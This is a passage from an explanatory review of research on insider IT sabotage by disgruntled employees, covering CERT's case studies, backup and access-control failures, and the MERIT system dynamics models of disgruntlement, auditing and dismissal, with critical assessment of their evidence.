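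Backups can also fail without being sabotaged. When one company dismissed a worker in a reorganisation, it escorted him to his desk and out of the building, disabled his remote access and changed the passwords, except for one that three people knew. He used it that night to delete programs he had written, some of which supported critical applications. The staff tried to restore them and found that the backups did not contain the data. He had been in charge of backups, but the company believed that he had not tampered with them and that nobody had ever tested them. Its operations in North and South America stopped for two days, which cost it more than $80,000.

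These cases show why an employer should keep several backup copies in different places, in the charge of different people, and regularly try to restore from them. Nobody with access to the live data should also control the backup media. Even an ordinary weekly copy to a company server would have been enough for the lead developer's employer.

### Mostly simple methods

The attacks needed less technical skill than the insiders' job titles might suggest. In 61% of the cases the methods were relatively unsophisticated, such as ordinary commands, information obtained from other people, or weaknesses in physical security. The other 39% involved at least one more advanced method, such as a script, a toolkit or a forged network address. (Elsewhere in the report the figure is 40%.)

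The division between sophisticated and unsophisticated attacks is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack was. The same command to delete a database would count as unsophisticated if an administrator typed it and sophisticated if it ran from a script. The database expert who created 1,800 hours of work for her old employer needed only a shared account and the ability to delete tables. The insiders' advantage was that they knew which systems and data mattered to the organisation and already had, or could easily get, the access needed to destroy them.

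Insiders carried out 56% of the attacks entirely by remote access, 35% entirely from the workplace, and 8% from both. Of the 39 organisations for which information was available, 87% allowed employees to connect remotely. Insiders carried out 42% of the attacks during working hours and 58% during evenings, weekends and holidays. Since normal working hours take up only about a quarter of the week, attacks were more frequent per hour during working hours than outside them.

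Keeney and colleagues suggest allowing remote access to email and less important data while restricting the most critical systems to people at the workplace. This would have obstructed many of the attackers, most of whom had already left the organization. It would also have slowed administrators who have to repair a server at night, and it would not have prevented the third of attacks that came from inside the building.

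### Discovery and identification

Most organisations learned of the attack from its effects. Someone noticed an irregularity in the data or the system in 63% of cases, and a system failed in 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, including customers in 24% and supervisors in 20%. Keeney and colleagues counted system administrators as security staff, so people whose job was to look for attacks can have made few of the discoveries.

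One computer technician broke into five of his company's customers' systems from home, replaced the company's programs with versions that would not run, and planted a virus that would disable the machines when someone restarted them. The next morning the programs failed, and the customers restarted their computers, as he had expected, and lost the programs completely. Two of the customers had to stop their retail business for two days, and his company had to fly staff to every site. Investigators later found that he had tried and failed to get into one of the systems three times before, but nobody had acted on those signs.

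Investigators were much better at working out who had done it. They used system logs to identify the insider in 70% of the cases, most often logs of remote access. They also used network addresses (33%) and phone records (28%). In 24% of the cases, they confirmed the insider's identity by examining his home equipment. Their success rate is high partly because the studies covered only solved cases.

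Remote access made the attacks easier but also made many of them traceable. One consultant who had set up an organisation's network could still log in after his contract ended. The new administrator noticed someone probing the network and tightened security, but the consultant got back in and compromised more accounts. Several weeks later, investigators found his remote connections in the server's logs and traced them to his home computer through his internet provider's records.

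Most of the insiders (76%) tried to hide their identity, their actions or both. One planted evidence against his supervisor. He fixed a network failure, but also put a logic bomb on the system and forged a log entry suggesting that the supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, and he presented it as proof that the supervisor had caused the failure. A log can at best connect an action to an account, so investigators still have to establish who was using the account and whether anyone has altered the log.

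### What the attacks cost

The attacks caused financial losses at 81% of the organisations, ranging from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars". While 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, only about 11% lost more than $1 million. Including the 19% with no reported financial loss, about three in five lost no more than $20,000, so the Omega case is a very poor guide to the usual loss.

The insiders also caused harm that the financial losses don't measure. Three quarters of the organisations suffered some disruption to their business, and 28% suffered some harm to their reputation. In 35% of cases the insider harmed a particular person, for example by attacking the reputation of a company's owner or threatening its officers. The cancer researchers' loss is also hard to measure in money.

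Even so, the distribution of losses should affect how much an employer spends on prevention. A small firm that expects to lose $10,000 in an unlikely attack cannot justify a second administrator's salary on that basis alone, but it can justify testing its backups and changing its passwords, which cost little and would have prevented or reduced many of the losses. The case for expensive controls depends on the risk of a rare disaster, and it is much stronger for organisations where one person could destroy something irreplaceable.

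### Controls that depend on the administrator

Keeney and colleagues chose their recommended controls by reading about attacks and working out what would have stopped them. This method is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it cannot show how often a control would work in practice or how many harmless changes it would delay. Collins and colleagues go further, stating that their recommended practices could have prevented every attack they studied or revealed it earlier, but they made that judgment in hindsight. Another problem is that system administrators usually set up and run the controls meant to restrain them.

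After hearing that bonuses would be low, an administrator at an international financial company built a logic bomb at home and moved it onto the company's servers over two and a half months as part of routine upgrades. It deleted 10 billion files, and the company expected repairs to cost more than $3 million. **Two-person approval**, which prevents anyone from changing a critical system until a second person agrees, would have given a colleague many chances to find the logic bomb while examining the upgrades.

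A rule that a second person must approve each change works only if the software enforces it and that person reads the change. It fails if an administrator can log in as a colleague and approve his own work, as many can, or if the colleagues collude. Collins and colleagues describe three people who ran the systems of an insurance data company and together sabotaged them for more than eight months, programming the computers to erase the evidence.

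A **trusted baseline** is a securely stored record of what each machine should contain, which the organisation regularly compares with the machine itself. A program calculates a short code, or checksum, from the contents of each file, and any change to the file changes the code. The comparison would show a new logic bomb as an unexpected file or an altered program. But software changes constantly, so someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. If the person who planted the bomb decides, he can approve it or add it to the baseline, and later comparisons will not flag it. The 2021 guide from Carnegie Mellon University recommends that someone other than the person who made a change should check it.

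Account audits have the same weakness. An administrator can leave his backdoor account off the list if he produces it, or vouch for the account if he reviews it. The auditor needs to take the list of accounts directly from the system and the names of current staff from human resources. It also helps to ask the supposed owners whether the accounts are theirs, because the administrator cannot easily answer for them.

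Logs need protection because an administrator can often edit or delete them. In one case, an administrator had written a program that displayed the time of her last login, and one morning it showed a login an hour earlier that she had not made. The intruder, a former employee, had deleted the usual record of his activity, but she had arranged for her account's activity to also go to a separate file that he did not know about, so she could see what he had done. He had been getting into as many as 16 of the company's systems every day. A separate file does not protect against the administrator who set it up, so copies of the logs should go to a machine that the administrators under review cannot control.

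The 2021 guide recommends that no one person both make and restore backups, and that somebody else take the tapes off site. A sole administrator who does all three can report successful backups for years without making any. A manager could discover this by asking an outside technician to restore a few files.

All of these arrangements require at least two competent people, which many of the small employers in the study may not have had. For a firm that can afford only one administrator, the 2021 guide suggests giving the logs to a manager or an independent reviewer and keeping the administrator out of the auditing. But a manager without technical knowledge may not understand the logs, and the firm still needs the administrator's cooperation to set this up. Omega never got that cooperation from Timothy Lloyd when it asked him to share access to the network.

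## The MERIT model of disgruntlement, 2003 to 2008

The percentages in the 2005 report show how many saboteurs had a grievance, a disciplinary record or a backdoor account, but not how one of these led to another. CERT's researchers also feared that personnel managers would read only the findings on behaviour, and IT departments only those on passwords. They used **system dynamics**, which models change over time with accumulated quantities, rates of change and feedback, to show how a case develops.

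A **stock** is an accumulated quantity, and a **flow** is a rate that raises or lowers it. An employee's anger can be a stock that slights add to and time drains. Its level at any moment is the starting level plus all inflows minus all outflows. Because anger drains slowly, it can stay high long after the last slight.

Feedback occurs when a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity again. In a **balancing loop**, the effect counteracts the original change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In a **reinforcing loop**, the effect adds to the original change, as when people with flu infect others, who infect still more. A modeller tells the two apart by counting the links in which a rise in one quantity lowers the next. The loop is balancing if the count is odd and reinforcing if it is even, including zero.

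The method suits problems in which the obvious remedy makes things worse. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, give the example of low-nicotine cigarettes, which people smoke more of and inhale more deeply. Similarly, dismissing a troublesome administrator may end the trouble in the office but prompt him to attack from home.

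### The Omega model and the 2004 workshop

Melara and colleagues, who worked at universities in Spain, Norway and Canada, modelled the attack on Omega Engineering in 2003, before CERT took up the method. Their simulation covers the 82 weeks to the end of July 1996. From week 20, about when Omega demoted Timothy Lloyd, the simulated Lloyd lashes out at colleagues every 12 weeks and disrupts the computers every six weeks. Both kinds of incident add to a stock of workplace discontent.

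The insider decides to attack when his discontent passes 0.3 on the model's scale. The managers dismiss him when they think it has passed 0.219, but they notice changes slowly, with an averaging time of 24 weeks. So although their threshold is lower, he decides at about week 60 and they don't dismiss him until week 74. In the meantime he stops disrupting the computers and quietly weakens their security, which falls to 40% of its normal level. The managers judge security by whether the computers are working, so they see nothing wrong.

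Week 60, counted back from the end of July, falls in late February 1996, about a week after the first test of the deletion code. Melara and colleagues chose the model's numbers to fit the chronology of the case, so this match is not evidence for the explanation. The outcome also depends heavily on those numbers. If discontent fades faster, the simulated Lloyd never decides to attack. If the managers take longer to notice his discontent, he prepares his attack but they never fire him.

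Melara and colleagues also tested "formal controls", such as dividing security duties among several people. Strong controls cut the simulated Lloyd's capacity to do damage to about a quarter. This result follows almost directly from one of their equations, which sets that capacity at one minus the level of controls. The model is more useful for showing how managers who react slowly to bad behaviour can give a saboteur months to prepare. It does not explain why Lloyd turned against Omega, because the researchers deliberately left out his psychology.

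In February 2004, 25 researchers from eight institutions met at Carnegie Mellon to look for a more general pattern. *Preliminary System Dynamics Maps of the Insider Cyber-threat Problem*, by Andersen, Cappelli and colleagues, reports that the group studying insiders worked from six publicised attacks because CERT could not show its confidential files to outsiders. Omega was one of the six. Two others were frauds, one by a bank's currency trader and one by a man who processed racing bets.

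The participants sketched how important quantities change over the years, and one drew an employer's precautions rising sharply after each attack and then declining until the next. The group used these sketches and two days of discussion to build a map with more than 4,000 feedback loops, and the modellers picked out three. In the "detection trap", an employer that does not look for violations finds few and sees no reason to start looking. In the "trust trap", managers who trust their staff check on them less, find less and trust them more. In "unobserved emboldening", a person who breaks rules without being noticed feels safer and goes further.

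Andersen and colleagues call these "only hypotheses", and the choice of cases is another reason for caution. The workshop's organisers picked the six cases partly because the employers had greatly trusted the insiders and had barely responded to warning signs. Cases chosen this way could suggest how trust weakens an employer's defences, but not how often that happens.

### Ian of iAssemble

CERT began its own project, MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat), in 2005. Its main purpose was teaching. Managers would try out policies in a simulation and see how they affected a fictional company. CERT was also comparing saboteurs with spies for a Defense Department research centre, and that work brought in Eric Shaw, the psychologist who had studied malicious insiders with Jerrold Post in the 1990s. With his help, CERT added to the model the personal weaknesses and stresses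 that Melara and colleagues had left out.

Because the real case files were confidential, CERT invented a company, iAssemble, and an administrator called Ian. In the version Moore and colleagues published in 2008, iAssemble sells computers built to order. Ian has been there since it opened in 1997. He has no degree, but he has worked his way up to sole system administrator and written most of the software that runs the assembly line.

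As the company grows, its founders hire Lance as lead administrator, above Ian, and James as a junior for Ian to train. Ian tells James that Lance will ruin the network, and stalls projects so that Lance's team misses its deadlines. After several coworkers complain, the company gives Ian a written warning. He responds by quarrelling with a colleague, who resigns the next day, and the company puts Ian on probation.

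Ian is testing a logic bomb and has created a backdoor account while things seem to improve. On 10 July 2001 the company fires him for bullying his coworkers, disables his access and changes the shared passwords. It does not know that James shared his own password with Ian months earlier. That night Ian logs in as James, uses the backdoor account and plants the bomb, which deletes the assembly software a week later.

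Much of this story comes from the Omega case. Ian, like Lloyd, loses his job on a 10 July. He also moves the company's software onto one server and ends up with the only backups, as Lloyd did. CERT considered the case representative in character of most of its sabotage cases. The disappointment, the quarrels and the forgotten password are typical, but the ending is much less so. Logic bombs were rare and most losses were small, so the case could give managers an exaggerated idea of the usual damage.

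### Seven observations about 30 cases

Many of the 49 files had too little detail to show how the case had unfolded, so the modellers chose 30 cases with fuller files. The description of the selection in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) suggests that some of the 30 came from the Defense Department centre's files. Moore and colleagues drew seven observations from the 30 cases, and the table compares them with the closest figures for the original 49.

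| Observation | The 30 MERIT cases | Closest figure for the 49 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The insider had personal predispositions that raised the risk | 100% | 30% had an arrest record |
| The insider had unmet expectations | 100% | 57% had a reputation as disgruntled |
| Stressful events, including sanctions, came before the attack | 97% | 92% attacked after a specific event |
| Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour | 97% | 80% had drawn attention for such behaviour |
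| The organisation missed technical precursors | 87% | 27% took technical steps to prepare |
| The insider created access paths unknown to the organisation | 75% | 60% compromised an account |
| The insider exploited weak access controls | 93% | No comparable figure |

A **personal predisposition** is a characteristic historically linked to malicious behaviour by insiders, such as a record of breaking rules. Moore and colleagues use predispositions to explain why one employee attacks when coworkers in the same conditions do not. A **behavioural precursor** is conduct towards people or work that precedes an attack and is associated with it, such as a sudden run of absences. A **technical precursor** is an equivalent action on a computer, such as creating a backdoor account.

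Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look. Band and colleagues had information on predispositions for only 60% of the sabotage cases, or about 18 people, so the 100% refers only to those 18. They also found worrying behaviour in 27 of the 30 cases (90%), but Moore and colleagues give 97% and do not explain the difference. The 75% for hidden access paths must also leave out some cases, because 75% of 30 is not a whole number.

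The figures for technical precursors differ widely mostly because the studies define the term differently. The 27% in the 2005 report covered steps such as testing a logic bomb. Moore and colleagues also count failing to make backups, failing to document software and using the internet inappropriately at work, which many harmless programmers have done.

### What hindsight contributes

All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, yet other people had regarded only 57% of the 49 as disgruntled. The selection of cases could explain much of the gap. The 57% is 28 people, all of whom could be among the 30. Openly angry employees leave behind complaints, warnings and witnesses, so their files are likely to be the fullest.

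An **unmet expectation** is also defined very broadly, as an unsatisfied assumption that the organisation will or will not do something, or that some condition will or will not exist. The examples include a low bonus, a missed promotion, limits on personal use of the computers and poor relations with coworkers. Nearly everyone who has worked for a few years has had one of these. Band and colleagues cite research by Dupre and Barling, who found that employees quite commonly feel victimised by a supervisor and often want revenge, but that most don't act on it because they fear the consequences.

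Hindsight probably explains the rest of the gap between 57% and 100%. The lower figure is based on how other people saw the insider, and the higher one on what researchers concluded from a file they knew ended in sabotage. A reader who knows that a man wrecked a server will look for a disappointment that led to it, and will usually find one. To measure this effect, someone would have to code the files of both saboteurs and harmless employees without knowing which were which.

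One of Band and colleagues' examples shows how broadly the label can apply. A man worked for an organisation that supplied emergency services with the addresses of people calling 911. He wanted to impress a new supervisor, who was due to start the next working day, by rescuing the system after a failure. Late on a Friday night he deleted the whole database and stole the backup tapes, and the region lost the service for many hours. Band and colleagues write that he "was not disgruntled", but if he is one of the 30, the 2008 count must include him among those with an unmet expectation.

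The coding of predispositions raises a more serious problem. Band and colleagues retell the case of the database expert who deleted her old employer's records. They add that she had a diagnosed depressive disorder and had complained of discrimination over her sex, race and national origin. In their account, she attacked after learning that this complaint had failed. They call her illness "clearly a personal predisposition that resulted in a personal need for revenge".

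That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The remarks she had reported and her employer's failure to act explain her anger at least as well as depression does. Very few people with depression delete a database. By attributing her actions to depression, the researchers also made it harder to see what her employer could have done differently.

The psychologists counted a characteristic only if it had been visible before the incident. This prevented them from treating the attack itself as a symptom, but they could still pick out the details of a person's life that fitted the outcome. Their categories also overlap. Poor hygiene and conflicts with coworkers appear both as signs of a predisposition and as behavioural precursors, so the same quarrel can count as both the cause and the result of an insider's anger.

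### The feedback loops

The 2008 model has six labelled loops, and the case of Ian illustrates all of them. For four years he has run the network as he likes. Each freedom his managers allow him soon seems normal, so he expects a little more. Moore and colleagues label this reinforcing loop R1. It causes no visible trouble as long as the managers keep giving way.

Disgruntlement starts with a **precipitating event**, which removes or restricts the freedom or recognition the insider has come to expect. For Ian it is the appointment of Lance. In other cases it was a demotion, a dismissal or a new supervisor who suddenly enforced rules that everyone had ignored. The insider's predispositions affect how fast his expectations rise and fall, so the same event may affect some employees much more than others.

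Ian's anger then shows in his behaviour, and his managers notice and punish him. They intend the punishment to reduce the bad behaviour (balancing loop B1). But it can also make him angrier and his behaviour worse, which leads to more punishment (reinforcing loop R2). Moore and colleagues think that the insider's predispositions largely determine which loop dominates.

The written warning seems to set off R2, since Ian responds with the quarrel that drives a colleague out. The final warning seems to set off B1, because he calms down, though he is building the logic bomb at the time. Band and colleagues include a loop for this, in which an insider reacts to punishment by hiding his misconduct better. A manager who judges a sanction by visible behaviour cannot tell whether the employee has reformed or is hiding his plans.

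In a real case that Band and colleagues describe, punishing an employee seemed only to make things worse. A 20-year-old webmaster at a government facility had been making offensive remarks, arriving late and ignoring requests for help. After the project manager warned him that further trouble would mean dismissal, he came in late seven more times. The managers restricted him to a single isolated server and limited his remote access. After another dispute, his supervisor drafted a dismissal letter but did not print it or mention it to him. The webmaster broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter, planted a logic bomb and made it look like the supervisor's work. The project manager thought the webmaster had meant to frighten the staff into keeping him.

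The restrictions may well have added to his anger, as R2 implies, but they were also a reasonable response to an employee with a record of technical security violations. His case fits the loop, but it does not show that a gentler response would have worked, because nobody can know what he would have done with full access.

In loop R3, Ian's backdoor account gives him access to the server that his managers don't know about, so he can act there with less risk of discovery. Feeling safer, he may take further steps, some of which give him more hidden access. Moore and colleagues expect this loop to matter most for cautious insiders. A person who acts in a rage or doesn't care about being caught may use his normal account.

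The trust trap from the 2004 workshop became loop R4, with one version for monitoring people's behaviour (R4a) and another for monitoring the computers (R4b). The loop is reinforcing because two of its links are negative (trust lowers monitoring, and a sense of risk lowers trust). It can continue for years because the managers believe their trust is based on evidence.

The lead developer who wiped the only copy of his organisation's source code had benefited from this kind of trust. Band and colleagues report that his managers never asked him for backups because they thought asking would show distrust of their employees. When a new manager did ask, the developer refused. By then he had worked for several years without backups or proper documentation, and a request that would have been routine at the start now seemed like an accusation.

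A reinforcing loop can also run the other way, with one discovery making managers more suspicious, so that they monitor more and discover more, including some harmless behavior. Moore and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring can make employees feel watched by "Big Brother" and damage morale, but none of their labelled loops includes this effect. A manager who relied on the diagram alone would conclude that more monitoring is always safer, when it could contribute to an employee's anger.

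### Two years in the simulation

Cappelli, Desai and colleagues had already turned an earlier version of these loops into a working simulation in *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)* (2006). The simulation covers two years in the life of an insider like Ian. They measure his freedom to use and control the computers in "freedom units", and company policy allows every employee 10. His unmet expectation is the freedom he expects minus the freedom he has.

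With a lax supervisor, the freedom the insider expects and the freedom he gets both start at 10 and rise together until about week 40. By then he has more than twice the freedom that policy allows, and even this supervisor will not grant more. After that, he expects slightly more than he gets, but the gap stays small and steady.

In the other run, a strict supervisor arrives in week 20. By then the insider's expectations have risen by about 40%, to roughly 14 units. The supervisor enforces the policy and cuts the insider's actual freedom to 10 units, leaving a gap of about four between what he expects and what he has. His disgruntlement climbs to nearly three times its normal level by about week 24. He starts to behave badly and receives two sanctions, which reduce his freedom further and widen the gap.

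After 20 weeks of indulgence have raised his expectations, they take about 72 weeks to fall back to roughly the policy level, around week 92. If this timing is at all realistic, a supervisor who gets through the first month without an outburst has no reason to assume that the employee has accepted the new rules.

The numbers deserve little weight. Nobody measured freedom units in a real case. The modellers chose how quickly expectations rise and fall, and they gave this insider a strong sense of entitlement, so the slow decline is largely an assumption. Cappelli and colleagues say the model needs further calibration before anyone uses it in training. Moore and colleagues later explain that such models can indicate whether an organisation would be better or worse off with a policy than without it, but not by how much or exactly when.

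### Sanctions and support

In the run with the strict supervisor, Cappelli and colleagues set "employee intervention", meaning support such as counselling, at only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they make the company more proactive, the insider's disgruntlement rises much less and he receives one sanction instead of two. They call successful intervention "a win-win situation" because it reduces both his anger and the need for sanctions that would increase it.

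The comparison between support and punishment is less informative than it seems. The 2006 model has a balancing loop in which support reduces disgruntlement, but no labelled loop in which punishment improves behaviour. Punishment appears only in the loop that makes the insider angrier, so support was bound to do better in the model, whatever happens in real workplaces. In 2008 Moore and colleagues added a loop, B1, in which punishment can improve behaviour, but they published diagrams without a new simulation, so they did not show how the two compare when punishment can work.

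The MERIT researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the effectiveness of their countermeasures "is not supported in the case data", because they could rarely get that kind of information. They also write that they learned "much more about what organizations should not do than what they should". Their recommendations rest on expert opinion and on their reading of cases in which the employer's response had failed. If a supervisor calmed an angry administrator with a frank conversation or a stern warning, no sabotage followed and no case file exists.

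The known cases don't settle the matter either, since counselling did not change Lloyd and punishment did not calm the database expert. Doing nothing is also risky. Band and colleagues found that most of the employers had ignored or missed rule violations, which may have encouraged the insiders to go further. The researchers called for studies of how different kinds of employees respond to discipline.

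Setting expectations early has the best case of the measures that Moore and colleagues propose. They advise employers to explain the rules on computer use when people join, apply them to everyone, define each job clearly and use regular reviews to correct misunderstandings. If R1 is right, limits in place from the start cause much less anger than limits imposed after years of freedom. At iAssemble, the founders could have told Ian before they hired Lance that the company would need a lead administrator with management experience, and what his own role would be. He might still have been angry, but he would not have had to work out his new position from the arrival of a new boss. Setting expectations early also costs little and treats employees fairly, whether or not any of them would have become dangerous.

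Moore and colleagues also want managers to recognise their employees' personal predispositions, which is much riskier advice. Few managers can judge another person's mental health, and the list of signs includes panic attacks and seizure disorders. An employee who learns that her employer treats an illness as a security risk has good reason to hide it, and then she cannot get the support that Moore and colleagues recommend.

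## The MERIT simulation of access, auditing and dismissal

An angry administrator can sabotage a company's systems only if he has access to them. The technical half of the 2006 simulation by Cappelli and colleagues tracks the insider's access, how much of it his managers know about, and what happens when they dismiss him. It connects to the half on disgruntlement in two ways. Anger leads the insider to prepare an attack, and his conduct eventually worries his managers enough to make them check his access.

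### Granted, created and discovered paths

Cappelli and colleagues sort access paths by how the insider got them. The organisation authorises a **granted path**, such as the tools a web administrator uses to publish the company's pages. The insider sets up a **created path** himself, for example by opening a new account or installing a hacking tool. A **discovered path** already existed, and the insider came across it or heard about it. For example, his ordinary login might also open a database he didn't know about.

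A path with any of these labels may be legitimate or illegitimate, and managers may or may not know about it. Administrators routinely create accounts as part of their job. Managers can also lose track of a path they granted, as when a company sets up a shared account for a team of developers and leaves it open after the project ends. Cappelli and colleagues assume that an employee's paths gradually multiply even if he doesn't seek them. If so, a long-serving administrator with a clean record may have more forgotten paths than a newcomer with bad intentions.

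### Known and unknown paths

The simulation has one stock for the paths the organisation knows about and another for the paths it doesn't. Four flows change them.

| Flow | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Adds an unknown path | The insider creates a backdoor account or steals a password |
| Forgetting | Turns a known path into an unknown one | A manager gives a developer the administrator password, keeps no record of it and later leaves the company |
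| Discovering | Turns an unknown path into a known one | An audit turns up an account that nobody authorised |
| Disabling | Removes a known path | Someone deletes the account or changes the shared password |

The managers do the discovering in this table, whereas a "discovered path" is one that the insider found. Over any period, the stocks change as follows:

unknown paths = earlier unknown paths + acquired + forgotten − discovered

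known paths = earlier known paths + discovered − forgotten − disabled

When the two lines are added, the forgotten and discovered paths cancel out, so only acquiring or disabling paths changes the total. If an audit finds five secret accounts, the insider keeps the same access until somebody closes them.

Suppose an administrator starts the year with eight access paths, all known to his managers. During the year, they forget two, he secretly creates two more, and an audit finds one of the four unknown paths. He now has seven known paths (8 − 2 + 1) and three unknown ones (2 + 2 − 1). If the company dismisses him, it can close the seven known paths, but it has no reason to look for the other three, which he can still use from home.

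In the simulation, managers fire the insider when they think he has become risky enough. Firing him closes all the known access paths at once but leaves the unknown ones open. This is more favorable to employers than the 49 cases, in which about a quarter of the saboteurs still had access that their employers had failed to disable.

Before resorting to dismissal, the simulated managers have two technical defences. They can audit the insider's access paths and close the ones they find, or they can limit his ability to create new ones. Either defence can interfere with his work if it removes access he needs. A cautious insider may give up if he learns that managers have found his hidden paths.

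The managers step up both defences only as their sense of risk rises, so an insider who stayed polite and hid his preparations well would give them little reason to do so.

### The attack rule

The simulated insider builds up "damage potential", a measure of how much harm he could do. It rises as he prepares, for instance by sabotaging backups or removing the spare capacity that keeps a critical service running. He attacks when two conditions hold:

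- his damage potential has reached a threshold that he sets for himself
- his disgruntlement is high enough

Cappelli and colleagues chose this rule because most of the real saboteurs wanted revenge, and someone who wants revenge may wait until he can do enough harm to satisfy him. Someone content to deface a website has a low threshold and can act within hours, while someone who wants to destroy every copy of the company's software has a high threshold and may need months. The rule also implies that an employer can prevent an attack by limiting the damage potential or reducing the anger.

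An attack greatly reduces the simulated insider's disgruntlement, but he can attack again if he has enough access paths left. The modellers were still investigating how much an attack relieves a real person's anger.

Logic bombs fit awkwardly into this scheme because the code runs by itself, so the insider may need no access path when it goes off. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that planting the bomb could count as the attack, in which case the attack has already happened by the time the company dismisses him.

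In their 2008 report, Moore and colleagues instead treat the logic bomb as an unknown access path, because it lets the insider act inside the network after he has lost every connection to it. This treatment is more useful because an employer can discover and disable a logic bomb, as it can a secret account.

### The runs at 50% and 80% audit quality

For the main run, Cappelli and colleagues set both the insider's inclination towards technical sabotage and his desire to conceal his actions to 1, the strongest setting, and "audit quality" to 50%.

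The insider's behavioural precursors, such as quarrels, begin in week 20, and technical precursors follow about four weeks later. The managers dismiss him at about week 32, after some 12 weeks of bad behaviour and eight weeks of technical preparation, and close every access path they know of. He still has enough hidden access to finish preparing after he leaves. His disgruntlement peaks at about week 35, and at about week 38 he attacks through the paths the managers missed.

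Cappelli and colleagues believe that behavioural trouble commonly comes before technical trouble. The simulation run is not evidence for this, because its results follow from their assumptions. They also mention a system administrator who installed a root kit, a tool for keeping hidden access to a machine, for reasons unrelated to sabotage. They write that some insiders install such tools as soon as they are hired, to make their work more convenient. In those cases the technical sign comes before any quarrel. Seven years later, in *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk*, Moore, Mundie and Collins (2013) called the idea that behavioural trouble comes first "just an inference not a firm conclusion".

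In the second run the modellers raised audit quality to 80% and changed nothing else. The insider still starts to prepare, and technical precursors still appear, but the audits keep his unknown paths so few that he never attacks, before or after his dismissal. When his attack threshold is 2 on the model's severity scale, he attacks if audit quality is 68% but not if it is 69%.

The edge is this sharp because an insider in the model carries out a full attack once his damage potential reaches 2 and does no damage below that. Real employees would have many different thresholds, so better audits would probably reduce attacks gradually. Someone satisfied with less damage would need less preparation, so stopping him would presumably take a better audit.

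### A score for access control

Cappelli and colleagues also wanted to show how an employer's control over access decays, so they combined the two kinds of lapse in one score:

access control quality = w_u × q_u + w_k × q_k, where w_k = 1 − w_u

Here q_u measures how well the organisation controls unknown paths, and q_k measures how well it controls known ones. The weights w_u and w_k set how much each measure counts, and the modellers gave unknown paths the greater weight. The score is perfect only if the employee has no unknown paths and needs all his known paths for his job.

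Each q falls as the number of offending paths rises relative to a maximum, beyond which another path would bring the insider no further benefit. For q_u, the offending paths are the unknown ones, and for q_k, they are the known paths he doesn't need. The modellers used a curve to turn these proportions into scores.

The administrator with three unknown paths illustrates the calculation, with a straight line in place of the curve. If the maximum is 10 paths, two of his seven known paths are needless, and w_u is 0.7, then q_u is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and q_k is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so the score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.73. The table shows what happens if the employer then takes various steps.

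| Situation (illustrative) | Unknown paths | Known but needless paths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| An audit finds one needless hidden path but nobody closes it | 2 | 3 | 0.77 |
| The employer finds that path and closes it | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| The employer closes the two known needless paths and finds nothing hidden | 3 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Only one hidden path remains | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |

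Closing the known paths (0.79) earns almost as much credit as finding and closing a hidden one (0.80). That may be reasonable for an employee who is staying, but it is badly misleading for one who is about to be dismissed. The employer will close the known paths anyway, so if it has not found and closed a hidden one, he will leave with three hidden paths instead of two.

The last row has a similar problem. A score of 0.93 may not be safe, because in several of the real cases one overlooked password was enough. The formula counts a path to a master account on the main server the same as a login to one minor program. An employer also can't work out its own score, because it would have to count the paths it doesn't know about. The modellers can count them only because they set up the simulation.

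### What the model can predict

The tipping point lies between 68% and 69%, but managers cannot use the model to find out how good their own company's audits are. Cappelli and colleagues left it to future work to determine what a given level of audit quality means in practice.

Nobody has matched the model's scale to any real audit. An employer could invent a measure, such as how many of ten planted test accounts the auditors find, but would have no reason to think that finding seven made the company safe.

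The rest of the model was not yet fully calibrated either, and Cappelli and colleagues planned to show it to experts in security, personnel and organisations. But they were confident that the simulations "accurately mimic the patterns and trends" in most of the cases.

That confidence rests on weak tests. In *An Experience Using System Dynamics to Facilitate an Insider Threat Workshop*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues describe building the model from 30 sabotage cases and then validating it against cases from the same set. A model should fit the cases its builders used, so this doesn't show how well it would fit new ones. In the 2006 paper, the team also compared the simulated curves with curves drawn for the fictional iAssemble. They had the same general shape, which shows only that the model could reproduce the team's own story.

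Another weakness of the finding that better audits prevent attacks is that the modellers assumed audits work. Band and colleagues, who developed the sabotage model alongside the MERIT team, say they "postulated" the mechanisms that reduce the problem and added them as balancing loops. They call their models descriptive, and say that predictive ones would need more data on how much each countermeasure reduces the risk. Auditing is one of these balancing loops in the 2006 simulation, so the runs show the effects of assuming that audits work, combined with the model's other assumptions.

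Band et al. and Moore et al. both use the modeller Dennis Meadows's list of five kinds of model output. The most demanding is an absolute and precise prediction, such as when and where the next attack will happen. The second is a conditional precise prediction, such as what an attack would cost a particular company. System dynamics models provide the third, a **conditional imprecise projection** of whether a policy would make things better or worse. The last two are current trends that may affect the future, and explorations of what follows from a set of assumptions, realistic or not.

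By this standard, the model supports the claim that an employer will suffer fewer attacks if it audits better. The tipping point has the form of a conditional precise prediction, which the researchers said their models could not provide. Given how the audit loop got into the model, "exploration of assumptions" may describe these runs better than the category the researchers chose.

CERT's later modelling has the same limits. The 2013 model by Moore and colleagues follows warning signs from the people who notice them to the analysts who could act on them. When the share of behavioural signs that reach the analysts rises from 9% to 90%, the simulated employer detects the threat after about 33 weeks instead of 63. The modellers got the 9% from a quick look at 60 cases and an "intuitive" sorting of which signs an average organisation would pass on. They held everything else constant, so the simulation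 apparently leaves out the extra false reports about harmless colleagues that more reporting would bring. It is believable that more reporting speeds up detection, but the 30-week difference should not be taken as an estimate for any real company.

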